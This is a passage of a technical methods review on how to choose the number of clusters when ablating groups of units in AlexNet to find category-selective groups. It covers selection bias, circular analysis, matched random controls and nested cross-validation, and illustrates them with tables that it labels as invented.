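Ward clustering and mixture models leave the researcher to choose k, which from here on means the number of final clusters, not the 65,827 summary points. Suresh and Carter used four-fold cross-validation to find the k at which removing one cluster most harms the network's performance on only one of the two super-categories. The text of their poster gives neither the range of k they tried nor the value they chose.

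### The rule as an algorithm

The simplest procedure that fits their description is:

1. Divide the images into four equal parts, or folds, each with the same mix of animate and inanimate images.
2. For each k in a chosen range, group the summary points into k clusters.
3. Remove each cluster in turn and measure the deficit on both super-categories, using the images in one fold.
4. Record the largest difference between the two deficits that any cluster produces. Do the same for the other three folds and average the four results.
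5. Keep the k with the highest average.

If D_A(c, f) and D_B(c, f) are the deficits on super-categories A and B when the network loses cluster c and classifies the images in fold f, the score for k is

G(k) = ¼ Σ_f max_c |D_A(c, f) − D_B(c, f)|

The following invented figures show the cluster with the largest gap at three values of k:

| k | Animate deficit | Inanimate deficit | Performance gap |
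|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

With two clusters, each contains about half the network, so removing either one ruins recognition of almost everything. With 40, each cluster is small enough that the remaining units can make up for most of the loss. The rule gives k = 8. The animate deficit is five times the inanimate one at k = 8 and still four times at k = 40, but the gap is smaller at k = 40 because both deficits are smaller.

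### One cluster or two

Suresh and Carter write that the best k occurs where "the performance distance between clusters is maximal". G(k) treats this distance as the difference between two deficits caused by one cluster. The phrase could also mean a contrast between two clusters, one that mainly affects animate images and one that mainly affects inanimate images. To calculate that contrast, the researcher keeps the sign of each cluster's gap, g = D_A − D_B, and subtracts the lowest g from the highest. The two readings can lead to different choices, as in this invented case:

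| k | Highest g | Lowest g | Largest gap for one cluster | Contrast between two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.30 | −0.28 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The one-cluster reading selects k = 8, which gives one strongly selective group. The two-cluster reading selects k = 12, which gives a less selective animate group but also an inanimate group to compare it with. The one-cluster reading seems more likely, because the sentence before the quoted one describes finding "a cluster" that affects one super-category. However, the two-cluster score is better for a researcher who wants a double dissociation.

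A researcher could also choose a separate k for each super-category. The animate group might then come from a clustering with k = 8 and the inanimate group from one with k = 12. Unlike groups from the same clustering, these two groups could share units.

A cluster with a larger performance gap does not necessarily harm "only one" category when removed. For example, if removing one cluster causes deficits of 0.80 and 0.30 in the two categories, and removing another causes deficits of 0.45 and 0.00, the first has the larger gap (0.50 versus 0.45), but only the second leaves the other category unharmed. Suresh calls the inanimate group in MobileNetV2 selective even though its removal also harmed animate recognition, so selectivity apparently did not require a near-zero deficit in the other category. The MobileNetV2 abstract does not give k or a rule for choosing it.

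### Which images pick the winning cluster

In the formula for G(k), the same images both pick the winning cluster and score it. The alternative is to pick the winner on three folds and score it on the fourth. Suresh and Carter do not report which they did. Here are two invented clusters, with their performance gaps in each fold:

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
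| Cluster P | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Cluster Q | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Larger of the two | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Picking the best cluster within each fold gives a score of 0.39, which combines results from both clusters because P is best in folds 1 and 3 and Q is best in folds 2 and 4. Using the other three folds to pick the cluster for each fold selects P every time and gives a score of 0.35. The same-fold score can never be lower than the held-out score, and using it tends to bias the choice towards larger values of k because they offer more clusters to pick from.

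The held-out gap also needs to keep its sign. If removing a cluster mainly harms animate recognition on the three folds but inanimate recognition on the fourth, using the absolute value would count that reversal as a success. Subtracting the deficits in the same order both times makes the held-out gap negative instead.

### Dividing the images

Cross-validation for clustering usually divides the items being clustered. Here the units are clustered, but the folds divide the images, which are the columns of the activation table. A closer precedent is a genetics method by Yeung, Haynor and Ruzzo, which Tibshirani and Walther (2005) describe in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*. It leaves out one experimental condition, clusters genes by their activity in the others, and checks whether genes in the same cluster also behave alike in the missing condition. Genes correspond to units and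 conditions to images, although this method scores similarity while Suresh and Carter's scores damage. Tibshirani and Walther doubt whether the genetics method can be extended to choosing the number of clusters.

Suresh and Carter do not report whether they repeated the clustering for each fold. If they clustered once, using all the images, each cluster contains the same units in every fold. The experimenter can then remove each cluster once, run the damaged network on all the images, and divide the results into folds afterwards. This tests whether the effect of removing a particular group carries over to other images. The test is not fully independent, because the held-out images helped to shape the clusters. But they did so only through the network's activations, not its errors, so the leakage is probably less serious than if those images were used to choose the best cluster.

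If the researchers repeated the clustering for each fold, each clustering used only the three-quarters of the images that were not held out. A strict version also has to repeat the k-means compression each time. This tests whether the whole procedure reliably finds a selective group, but it produces four different sets of clusters to remove instead of one, and the researchers still need a final clustering at the chosen k.

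It is also unclear which images Suresh and Carter used. They say they divided "the training set", which could mean the photographs used to train AlexNet or a set they reserved for choosing k. Classifiers usually do better on the images they were trained on, which might help explain how sensitivity could fall by as much as 0.8.

Small folds make the scores noisy. With 50 images of each category in a fold, a sensitivity of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two values of k means little. The researcher also has to decide whether to assign photographs to folds individually or by label. If every fold contains huskies, a cluster that matters only for a few breeds of dog could do well in all four folds. Keeping all the huskies in one fold is a harder test of whether a cluster matters for animals in general.

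### Matching clusters between folds

The numbers assigned to clusters are arbitrary, so if the researcher repeats the clustering in each fold, cluster 3 in one fold may contain the same units as cluster 7 in another. G(k) can still be calculated because it uses only the best cluster in each fold, but a high average does not show that the best cluster was the same group of units in every fold.

von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes the minimal matching distance, which compares two clusterings of the same n points under the most favourable renumbering. If C(i) and C′(i) are the cluster numbers of unit i in the two clusterings, and π is a way of renumbering the second, the distance is

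d = min_π (number of units with C(i) ≠ π(C′(i))) / n

Suppose the mixed pair from the six-unit example joins the animate pair in one fold and the inanimate pair in another:

| | Animate pair | Inanimate pair | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster numbers in fold 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Cluster numbers in fold 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Four of the six numbers differ at first, but after swapping 1 and 2 in the second fold, only the mixed pair's do, so the distance is 2/6, or 0.33. Eight clusters have 40,320 possible renumberings and 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. If the researcher repeats the compression, each fold has different summary points, so the comparison has to use the original units.

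The distance covers the whole network, so it can stay small even when the winning cluster changes a lot. If the winning cluster has 500 units and all of them move to other clusters, the distance for AlexNet rises by less than 0.001. A direct comparison of two winning clusters is more informative. Their overlap is the number of units they share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. If one has 5,000 units, the other has 4,000 and they share 3,000, the overlap is 3,000/6,000, or 0.5. A researcher could also keep only the units that belong to the winning cluster in at least three of the four folds and test that smaller group on new images.

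### What replaces k in HDBSCAN

With HDBSCAN, the researcher varies the minimum cluster size and m together, instead of k, and calculates the performance gap for each setting. For example, minimum sizes of 200, 1,000 and 5,000 units might produce 30, 9 and 2 clusters.

The researcher should list the results by setting rather than by number of clusters, because two settings can both produce nine clusters with different members. One setting can also produce nine clusters in one fold and six in another, which leaves at least three without a partner when the researcher matches them. Units labelled as noise should not count as a matching cluster, because all they have in common is that the algorithm left them out. If a setting labels every unit as noise, there is no cluster to remove, so the natural score is zero.

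The results should include the share of units classed as noise alongside the gap, because a setting that leaves 60% of the units unassigned may score badly for that reason alone.

### Criteria that ignore the task

Statisticians also choose k by methods that use only the activation profiles, without testing the damaged network. One of them, the gap statistic, is unrelated to the performance gap despite the similar name.

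| Criterion | What it measures | Chosen k | Can the answer be one group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance gap | How selectively the loss of one cluster harms a category | Largest gap | No |
| Silhouette | How much closer units are to their own cluster than to the next | Highest average | No |
| Bayesian information criterion (BIC) | How well k bell-shaped clouds fit the profiles, with a penalty for complexity | Lowest BIC | Yes |
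| Gap statistic | How much tighter the clusters are than in data without groups | Smallest k that k + 1 does not clearly beat | Yes |
| Prediction strength | How well the clusters in one sample predict those in another | Largest k that scores at least 0.8 or 0.9 | Yes |
| Stability | How little the clusters change when the data change slightly | Lowest instability | No |

**Silhouette.** Rousseeuw, in *Silhouettes*, proposed the average silhouette width as a guide to the number of clusters. If a is a unit's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

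s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A unit alone in its cluster scores 0. With Ward clustering, the six-unit example has an average silhouette of 0.60 for two clusters, 0.73 for three and 0.49 for four, so three is the best choice by this criterion. A cutoff of 0.5 can be too strict, although researchers often treat a lower average as a sign that the data have no reliable clusters. Dalmaijer and colleagues simulated three partly overlapping groups that k-means separated accurately, even though the silhouette was below 0.5.

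The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for a mixture model with p estimated values and likelihood L, fitted to n points, is p ln n − 2 ln L. With 1,000 images, an extra spherical component adds 1,002 values: its share, its variance and the 1,000 coordinates of its centre. For 65,827 summary points, the extra component lowers the BIC if it raises the log-likelihood by an average of more than 0.084 per point. With full covariance matrices, the average increase has to exceed 42 per point. The chosen k may therefore depend heavily on the form of the covariance matrix.

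BIC also selects a number of Gaussian components, which need not correspond to natural groups. Activations after a ReLU include many zeros and a few large values, so the model may need several components to describe one group of units. Removing the units in only one of those components would leave the rest of the group working.

**Gap statistic.** Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compare the spread within clusters, W(k), with the spread expected in reference data that have no groups:

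Gap(k) = E*[ln W(k)] − ln W(k)

Here E* is the average over simulated reference data. W(k) tends to fall as k rises even when there are no groups, and comparing it with the reference data corrects for this. Dalmaijer and colleagues point out that the method is designed for well-separated clusters, so it may be unreliable if units vary continuously in what they respond to.

The chosen number of clusters, k, can depend as much on the rule for reading the curve as on the curve itself. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* includes an invented curve that is highest at k = 6 and has an earlier peak at k = 3. Taking the maximum gives 6. Taking the smallest k within one standard error of the maximum gives 5, and the rule of Tibshirani and colleagues, which stops once the next value is not clearly better, gives 3. The performance gap has the same problem, and Suresh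 and Carter take the maximum.

**Prediction strength.** Tibshirani and Walther cluster a training sample and a test sample separately. For each test cluster, they calculate the share of its pairs that are also in the same training cluster. The lowest share is the prediction strength. Counting pairs avoids having to match test clusters to training clusters. The same calculation works for two image folds. When the mixed pair changes sides in the six-unit example, only two of the six pairs in the group of four stay together, so the prediction strength is 0.33.

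The criterion can reject groups that look convincing in a tree. Tibshirani and Walther applied hierarchical clustering to gene activity from 85 breast cancer patients. An earlier study had described at least four classes of tumour in these patients, but the prediction strengths for two, three and four clusters were 0.53, 0.42 and 0.34, all well below the cutoff of 0.8.

**Stability.** Von Luxburg describes clustering several altered copies of the data and choosing the k at which the results differ least. Instability tends to rise with k even in data without groups, so it needs correcting before different values of k are compared. This method can usually detect a k that is too large but not one that is too small. For example, if two of three groups lie close together, k-means with k = 2 will join those two every time, and the result is stable but wrong. Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020),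 in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, address this with a score that also falls if a cluster itself divides into stable parts.

Instability can also lower the performance gap. Von Luxburg describes a proof that, for two well-separated groups in one dimension, k-means with k = 3 and suitable starting centres splits one group about half the time and the other group the rest. Suppose an animate group stays whole in two folds, with a gap of 0.40, and splits in the other two, where each half can compensate for the other's removal and the gap is 0.08. The average gap is then 0.24.

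The criteria can still disagree when the clusters are perfectly stable. In the six-unit example, suppose the mixed pair can compensate for the loss of the animate pair. With three clusters, removing the animate pair might cause deficits of only 0.10 and 0.02, a gap of 0.08. With two clusters, the experimenter removes both pairs together, and the deficits might be 0.60 and 0.25, a gap of 0.35. If no other cluster has a larger gap, the performance gap selects k = 2, although the silhouette selects k = 3. Neither choice is a mistake, because the silhouette describes how the responses are arranged, while the performance gap depends on how the later layers use them.

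The performance gap is the more relevant criterion for finding a group to ablate, if the researcher measures it on held-out images. It cannot show that the groups are natural, and prediction strength between folds would be a useful addition because it measures whether the same units are clustered together across folds.

Another option is to fix k in advance, which avoids the search. Hod and colleagues used 16 clusters for their smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet, and measured the damage on images not used to form the clusters. They also tried 8 and 12 clusters on a CIFAR-10 network. They compared the clusters with random groups using a statistic that averages 0.98 when there is no difference. With 8, 12 and 16 clusters based on activations across the whole network, the statistic was 1.49, 1.44 and 1.40 for overall damage, and 0.98, 1.04 and 0.97 for the range of damage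 across classes. The choice of k made little difference to either result, but it could matter more outside this range.

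## How the choice of clusters can mislead, and the controls that help

Suresh and Carter's rule always yields a cluster, because in any network some value of k gives the widest performance gap and some cluster is responsible for it. That cluster may be a group the network uses mainly for animals, but a wide gap can also result from chance, the cluster's size or its position in the network.

### The largest of many noisy gaps

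With 50 images of each category in a fold, the standard error can be about 0.07 for each deficit, and therefore about 0.10 for the gap between two deficits. A cluster with no true gap could easily have a measured gap of 0.15.

Trying every k from 2 to 20 means testing 2 + 3 + … + 20 = 209 clusters, and the rule keeps the one with the largest gap, which noise has probably exaggerated. Suppose no cluster has a true gap, and each of the n measured gaps g follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. For any positive number t,

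exp(t E[max g]) ≤ E[exp(t max g)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t g)] = n exp(t²σ²/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms and choosing the t that gives the lowest limit, √(2 ln n)/σ, leads to

E[max g] ≤ σ √(2 ln n)

For 209 clusters and a noise of 0.10, the limit is 0.10 × √(2 ln 209), or about 0.33. A search could therefore produce a gap of about 0.3 even in a network with no selective groups.

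The limit holds whether or not the gaps are independent, but overlap between clusters lowers the actual figure. The 38 different groups that a Ward tree gives for the same range of k are often nested. Removing a group does similar damage to removing a slightly larger group that contains it, so their gaps tend to rise and fall together, which leaves fewer independent chances for a large gap to arise from noise. If all 209 gaps were always equal, the largest would average zero.

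Ignoring the sign of the gaps has the opposite effect. A gap of −0.30 then counts as 0.30, so each cluster has two ways to win, and n in the formula becomes 418. Searching over more settings also raises the limit:

| Search, with noise of 0.10 and no true gaps | Limit on the average winner | Average winner if all gaps were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 38 groups from one Ward tree | 0.27 | 0.21 |
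| 209 clusters | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 209 clusters, ignoring sign | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 209 clusters from each of three algorithms | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 209 clusters from each of ten random starts | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Averaging over four folds reduces the inflation only if the researcher averages before choosing a cluster. If the clusters are the same in every fold, averaging each cluster's gap across folds first halves the noise to 0.05 and halves the inflation too. Taking the widest gap in each fold and then averaging those four gaps, as in the formula for G(k), leaves the inflation as large as before.

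Similar inflation occurs when researchers tune ordinary classifiers. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, created data sets with 20 samples in each of two classes and no real difference between the classes, so any classifier should be wrong half the time. They tuned two kinds of classifier by choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validated error. That error was below 30% in 18.5% of the data sets for one kind and in 38% for the other, although both did no better than chance on new data.

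In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned a classifier step by step on each of 1,000 small samples, using four-fold cross-validation as Suresh and Carter did. The average cross-validated error kept falling, but the true error began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps because the later adjustments fit chance features of the sample. Cawley and Talbot conclude that a score used to choose settings needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be right on average.

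Using more images lowers the variance. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, and using 2,000 from each category reduces the noise in a gap to about 0.016 and the limit for 209 clusters to 0.05. The researcher should also measure the selected cluster again on images not used to choose it.

Noise from the images probably does not explain the MobileNetV2 result. Removing the animate group produced a gap of 0.77, whereas the limit for 209 clusters would be about 0.39, even ignoring sign, if there were 39 test images per category. But groups of units also differ in ways that more images won't average out. If a random group happens to contain several units important for animals, its gap is real and will reappear on new photographs.

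### Cluster size

The choice of k also determines how many units the experimenter removes at once. Removing a very large cluster harms both categories, and removing a very small one may harm neither, so the difference in harm tends to be greatest at intermediate sizes, whether or not the network has natural groups.

Consider an invented network with no groups, in which every unit contributes equally to everything but animals are harder to recognise than objects. The animate deficit stays at zero until the experimenter has removed 10% of the units, then rises steadily to 0.80 at 20%. The inanimate deficit does the same between 20% and 30%. The experimenter divides the units at random into k equal groups and removes one:

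| k | Share of units removed | Animate deficit | Inanimate deficit | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule selects k = 5, with a gap of 0.80, but removing any fifth of the network's units would have produced the same gap. The gap would also appear on new images, because the network loses accuracy more easily on some categories than on others.

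Clusters also differ in size at the same k. Comparing a cluster that has 60% of the units with one that has 5% mostly compares heavy damage with light damage. The researcher can separate the effect of size by plotting each cluster's gap against the number of units removed, alongside the gaps for random groups of the same size. In the invented network, the winning cluster would fall exactly on the line for random groups.

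### Layer membership

Removing groups of the same size can still do very different amounts of damage if the groups come from different layers. Removing 43,264 units from AlexNet's first convolutional layer would leave 85% of that layer working, but removing the same number from the fifth would remove the whole layer. The later layers would then receive the same zeros for every image, so the network would always give the same answer. If that answer were "tow truck" and accuracy started at 90% for both categories, lenient scoring would give an animate deficit of 0.90 and an inanimate deficit of −0.10. The gap of 1.00 would be entirely due to response bias.

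Clustering may partly sort units by layer, because first-layer units respond to almost any photograph and units in later layers tend to respond to fewer. Layers can also differ in how strongly their units respond, which affects the distances between raw response profiles. A cluster that looks like the network's units for animate things might therefore be a large part of one late layer.

The control is a matched random group, which has the same number of units in each layer as the cluster. If only the total is matched, removing the cluster could do far more damage than removing the random group just because of where the cluster's units are. Suppose a cluster of 5,000 units has 3,000 in the fifth convolutional layer and 500 in the dense layers. A random 5,000 units from the whole network would have about 330 in the fifth convolutional layer and 60 in the dense layers, with most of the rest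 in the first two layers.

Max pooling can make up for the loss of scattered positions within a channel, so removing randomly scattered units may do less harm than removing a cluster that contains solid blocks of positions. To give the matched group the same blocks, the researcher can reassign channels at random within each layer. For example, if the cluster contains the central 20 positions of channel 7, the matched group might contain the central 20 positions of channel 112. Dense layers have no positions, so there the researcher reassigns individual units.

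It may also help to swap channels only with others of similar average activation, because zeroing a very active unit changes more than zeroing a less active one. But matching the groups on how strongly they respond to animals would remove the difference that clustering is supposed to find.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) makes a general case for controls of this kind. Rubinov estimates that more than 3,000 studies of brain networks over a decade had a circularity problem, in which researchers inadvertently present existing knowledge as a new discovery. Rubinov proposes building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing each new claim against it. For AlexNet, the known facts include the number of units the experimenter removes and the layers they come from.

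### Using the same images twice

An analysis is circular if the researcher uses the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Splitting the data after making the choice does not help, as Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They scanned people's brains while the people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select the voxels (small volumes of brain) that responded differently under different conditions. They then split the scans into training and test halves, and tried to work out from the activity in the test half which judgement a person was making and which category of object the person saw.

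Accuracy was above 90% for both the judgement and the category. It was just as high when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers and repeated the analysis, because some of the many voxels matched the conditions in both halves of the data by accident, and the selection had picked those out. When the researchers selected voxels using data independent of the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75% and remained significant.

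The equivalent mistake with clusters is to use all the images to choose the cluster with the widest gap, then divide the same images into four folds and report a wide gap in every fold. The agreement between folds is weak evidence because the images in all four were used to choose the cluster.

Such mistakes were common in brain imaging. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them. They do not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, because a claim may not depend on the distorted result and the distortion may be small.

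A test of the gap, D_A − D_B, can be biased even when the cluster was chosen for the most total damage, D_A + D_B, to avoid circularity. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that this can happen when the two conditions have different amounts of data. Suppose there are 50 animate images and 200 inanimate ones, and the network fails on about half of each. The animate deficit then has four times the variance of the inanimate one. If choosing the largest total inflates it by 0.10, about 0.08 of that falls on the animate deficit and 0.02 on the inanimate one, which adds a false 0.06 to the gap. Using equal numbers of images would prevent this.

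Cross-validating k does not validate the chosen cluster, because the score at the chosen k is the highest of many and so overstates how well that choice will perform on new images. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* separates choosing a model from assessing it, and notes that researchers have tended to report the error from selection as if it came from assessment.

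Nested cross-validation uses separate images for the two tasks. An outer loop divides the images into, say, five parts and holds out one at a time. Within the other four parts, the researcher runs the whole search, including the clustering, the choice of k by four-fold cross-validation and the choice of cluster. The researcher then removes that cluster and measures its gap on the outer part. The following results are invented:

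| Outer part | Chosen k | Gap in the search | Gap on the outer part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Average | | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The honest estimate is 0.25. The third search found the widest gap of the five, but it almost disappeared on new images.

When Varma and Simon tried nested cross-validation on their own data, its error estimates were very close to the errors on independent data. However, the average of 0.25 describes the search procedure, which chose a different cluster each time, so the researcher still needs another set of images to measure the cluster that the final search selects.

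### Continuous variation

K-means, Ward clustering and mixture models will divide a continuum as readily as separate groups, so finding eight clusters is not evidence that the network contains eight kinds of unit.

Clustering creates differences between the clusters' average responses even when the units form no real groups, so finding such differences isn't enough to show that the groups are real. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) drew 100 points from a single bell-shaped cloud and divided them into three clusters. Over 2,000 repetitions, a standard test for a difference between two clusters gave false positives far too often. Clustering only some of the points and assigning the rest to the resulting clusters didn't fix this, because the assignment used the same measurements as the test. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes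 the same problem for tests of one measurement at a time, which here would mean the responses to a single image.

Gao and colleagues' test accounts for the clustering by comparing the distance between two clusters' centres only with distances at which the algorithm would still have found those clusters. In one of their examples, the centres are 4 apart, and the algorithm finds the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. A distance of 4 is less surprising when the comparison starts at 2.8 than when it starts at zero. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) provides a similar test for k-means.

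The hierarchical version assumes independent, bell-shaped noise with the same variance in every measurement, which fits activations after a ReLU poorly. Performance gaps avoid this problem because they come from the network's answers. But a report that units in the animate cluster respond more to animals than other units do only describes what the clustering would produce anyway.

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty deciding whether neurons come in distinct types. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how neurons respond to images or films. Each model learns a list of numbers describing what each neuron responds to, and the researchers clustered these lists. They trained each model from three different random starting values (seeds) and checked whether the same neurons ended up together. They measured this with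 the adjusted Rand index, which compares whether two clusterings put each pair of neurons in the same cluster. It is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for chance agreement.

For neurons in mouse visual cortex, the researchers tried 5 to 60 clusters in steps of 5. If the neurons formed a definite number of types, agreement should have peaked at that number, but there was no clear peak. They then added a training penalty that pulled the neurons into clusters, which doubled the agreement but did not produce a peak. A stronger penalty made the clusters look more distinct in plots, but the models predicted the neurons' responses less well and agreement did not improve. The researchers conclude that these neurons probably vary continuously in what they respond to.

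The method can find types when they exist. In marmoset retina, where biologists already recognise distinct cell types, the agreement was 0.96 and the clusters closely matched the known types. This makes the absence of a peak in mouse cortex more convincing, but it does not show that AlexNet's units also form a continuum. Nellen and colleagues retrained models that predict recordings from the same neurons, so varying the seed in their study is not equivalent to retraining an image classifier.

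Removing units from one end of a continuum can have a selective effect even though the cut is arbitrary. To look for a real boundary, the researcher can rank the units by their distance from the cluster's centre and remove them in successive bands of equal size. If the cluster is a separate group, the selective effect should fall sharply in the first band outside it. A gradual decline would suggest a continuum. Each band has to be large enough for its removal to do measurable damage, so this test only works for large clusters.

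A high silhouette is also evidence of separate groups. Dalmaijer and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with no groups, and the average silhouette never reached 0.5 with k-means or mixture models. They did not run this check on HDBSCAN, which seems more likely to give false positives. In simulations with two groups that nearly merged, the silhouette reached 0.5 in 38% of 160-point data sets with HDBSCAN and in none with k-means. All these simulations used two measurements per point, so a cutoff of 0.5 may behave differently with profiles over thousands of images.

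Checking whether the clusters stay the same when some points are left out at random is less useful. Mourer and colleagues point out that a large data set usually gives nearly the same clusters each time, even if they are wrong. With 658,272 units, this stability would be almost guaranteed. They recommend adding noise to the measurements instead, which moves points across boundaries that run through dense regions.

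An untrained network provides another comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several popular methods for explaining neural networks also give plausible results for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard methods found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. A researcher could cluster the units of an AlexNet with random weights and compare the silhouettes with those of the trained network. If they are equally high, the clusters need not reflect anything the network learned. The ablation test can't be repeated this way, because a network with random weights can't recognise anything.

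### Changes of seed, image set and network

A cluster may also depend on the starting centres, the photographs or the training run, none of which the researcher intended to study.

Repeating the search with ten seeds is useful only if the researcher reports all ten results, because choosing the best one makes the inflation worse, as the earlier table shows. For each seed, the researcher can record the held-out gap and how many units the winning cluster shares with those from other seeds. If the gap is always about 0.30 but the clusters share few units, the network may have many interchangeable groups with similar effects, in which case no single one should be called the animate group.

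Unit 5,000 in one network has no particular relation to unit 5,000 in a retrained one, so the researcher cannot compare lists of units across networks. The researcher can instead show every network the same photographs and compare the average activation profiles of the winning clusters. A more basic check is to count how many networks contain a cluster with a wider gap than that network's own matched random groups. Finding such a cluster in nine of ten networks would support a claim about AlexNets in general, not just about one network.

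### A corrected protocol

Before starting, the researcher sets aside a test set of photographs that the network did not see in training, and uses the remaining images for the search. The researcher should also fix the range of k, the scoring method and the replacement for removed activations beforehand.

1. **Nested cross-validation.** Run the complete search inside each outer part, as above. This shows whether the procedure finds clusters whose gaps carry over to new images.
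2. **The untouched test set.** Run the search once more on all the search images, keep one cluster, and measure its deficits on the test set. If the result is disappointing and the researcher goes back to try another k, the test set has become part of the search, and a new one is needed.
3. **Matched random groups.** Put random groups through the same search for a maximum. To do this, reassign the channels at random within each layer and apply the same reassignment to every cluster at every k. Each random group then has the same size, layers and overlaps as the cluster it replaces. Find the random group with the widest gap on the search images, measure that group on the test set, and repeat the process many times.
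4. **New categories.** Test the chosen cluster on labels that played no part in the search. A researcher could choose the cluster using 199 of ImageNet's 398 animal labels and test it on the other 199, then compare animals with something other than the original objects.
5. **Repeated seeds.** Repeat the search with other seeds, other image sets and, if possible, retrained networks, and report every result.
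6. **A report of every k tried.** For each k, give the number and sizes of the clusters and the widest gap, alongside the widest gaps from the random searches.

The search in step 3 is essential because it is unfair to compare the best of many groups with single random groups. With noise of 0.10 and no true gaps, a gap of 0.25 is wider than 99.4% of the gaps from single random groups. But about 73% of searches through 209 independent groups would find a gap at least that wide. Kriegeskorte and colleagues apply the same principle to mapping brain activity. They simulated 1,000 data sets without any effect, recorded the largest active region in each, and used the results to set the size that a real region had to exceed.

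If b of B random searches produce a test gap at least as wide as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

If three of 199 random searches do as well as the real search, p is 4/200, or 0.02. For a Ward tree with 38 groups, the random searches would require 7,562 ablations, which is slow but feasible for a network as small as AlexNet. Fixing k in advance, as Hod and colleagues did, removes the need to repeat a search over k.

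Step 4 requires new photographs of animals as well as new objects to compare them with. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under D. They selected the region by comparing A with D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The second comparison should have been significant in about 5 of 100 simulations, but it was significant in 20, because the selection had favoured places where noise raised the response to A. If a cluster is chosen for its effect on certain animal photographs, its measured effect on those photographs will likewise be exaggerated, whichever objects they are compared with.

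| Step | Pitfall it removes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nested cross-validation | Inflated estimate of what the search achieves | The estimate does not belong to any one cluster |
| Untouched test set | Inflated gap for the chosen cluster | The gap may come from its size or layers |
| Matched random groups | Size, layer and lucky groupings | The cluster may be a slice of a continuum |
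| New categories | A result that depends on particular labels | Animals may share a background or texture |
| Repeated seeds, images and networks | A result that depends on one run | All the networks may learn the same bias from the same photographs |
| Report of every k | A hidden search over k | Unreported choices of algorithm or scoring |

An effect caused by response bias can pass every step, so the researcher also has to report false alarms. A cluster that is only a slice of a continuum can pass too, because removing it may have a real effect on new images and in new networks. The evidence that a cluster is a separate group comes from the silhouettes, the comparison with an untrained network and the test of the cluster's boundary, which may not give a clear answer.

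## What the clustering experiments found

Two experiments at Colorado found groups of units whose removal mostly harmed one super-category. Suresh and Carter did not report a comparison with random groups, and neither did Suresh in the later abstract. Hod and colleagues made that comparison in other networks and found that clusters often matter more than random groups, but that the damage from removing them is rarely concentrated in particular classes.

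### AlexNet

Suresh and Carter report that removing a cluster from AlexNet lowered sensitivity to the target super-category by 0.6 to 0.8, and they describe the deficits as specific to that category. If these are absolute reductions, the damaged network got most of the category's images wrong.

The text of their poster does not give the deficit on the other category, so a reader can't calculate the performance gap. It also omits the clustering algorithm, the chosen k, the number of units in each cluster, and whether random groups of the same size did similar damage. The missing cluster sizes are probably the most serious omission, because a loss of 0.8 would be remarkable after removing 1% of the units but much less surprising after removing 40%.

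Suresh and Carter also found that removing units in the middle layers had more effect on animate images, while no layer stood out for inanimate ones. They do not say which layers they count as the middle or how many units they removed from each, so the pattern could come from differences in layer size.

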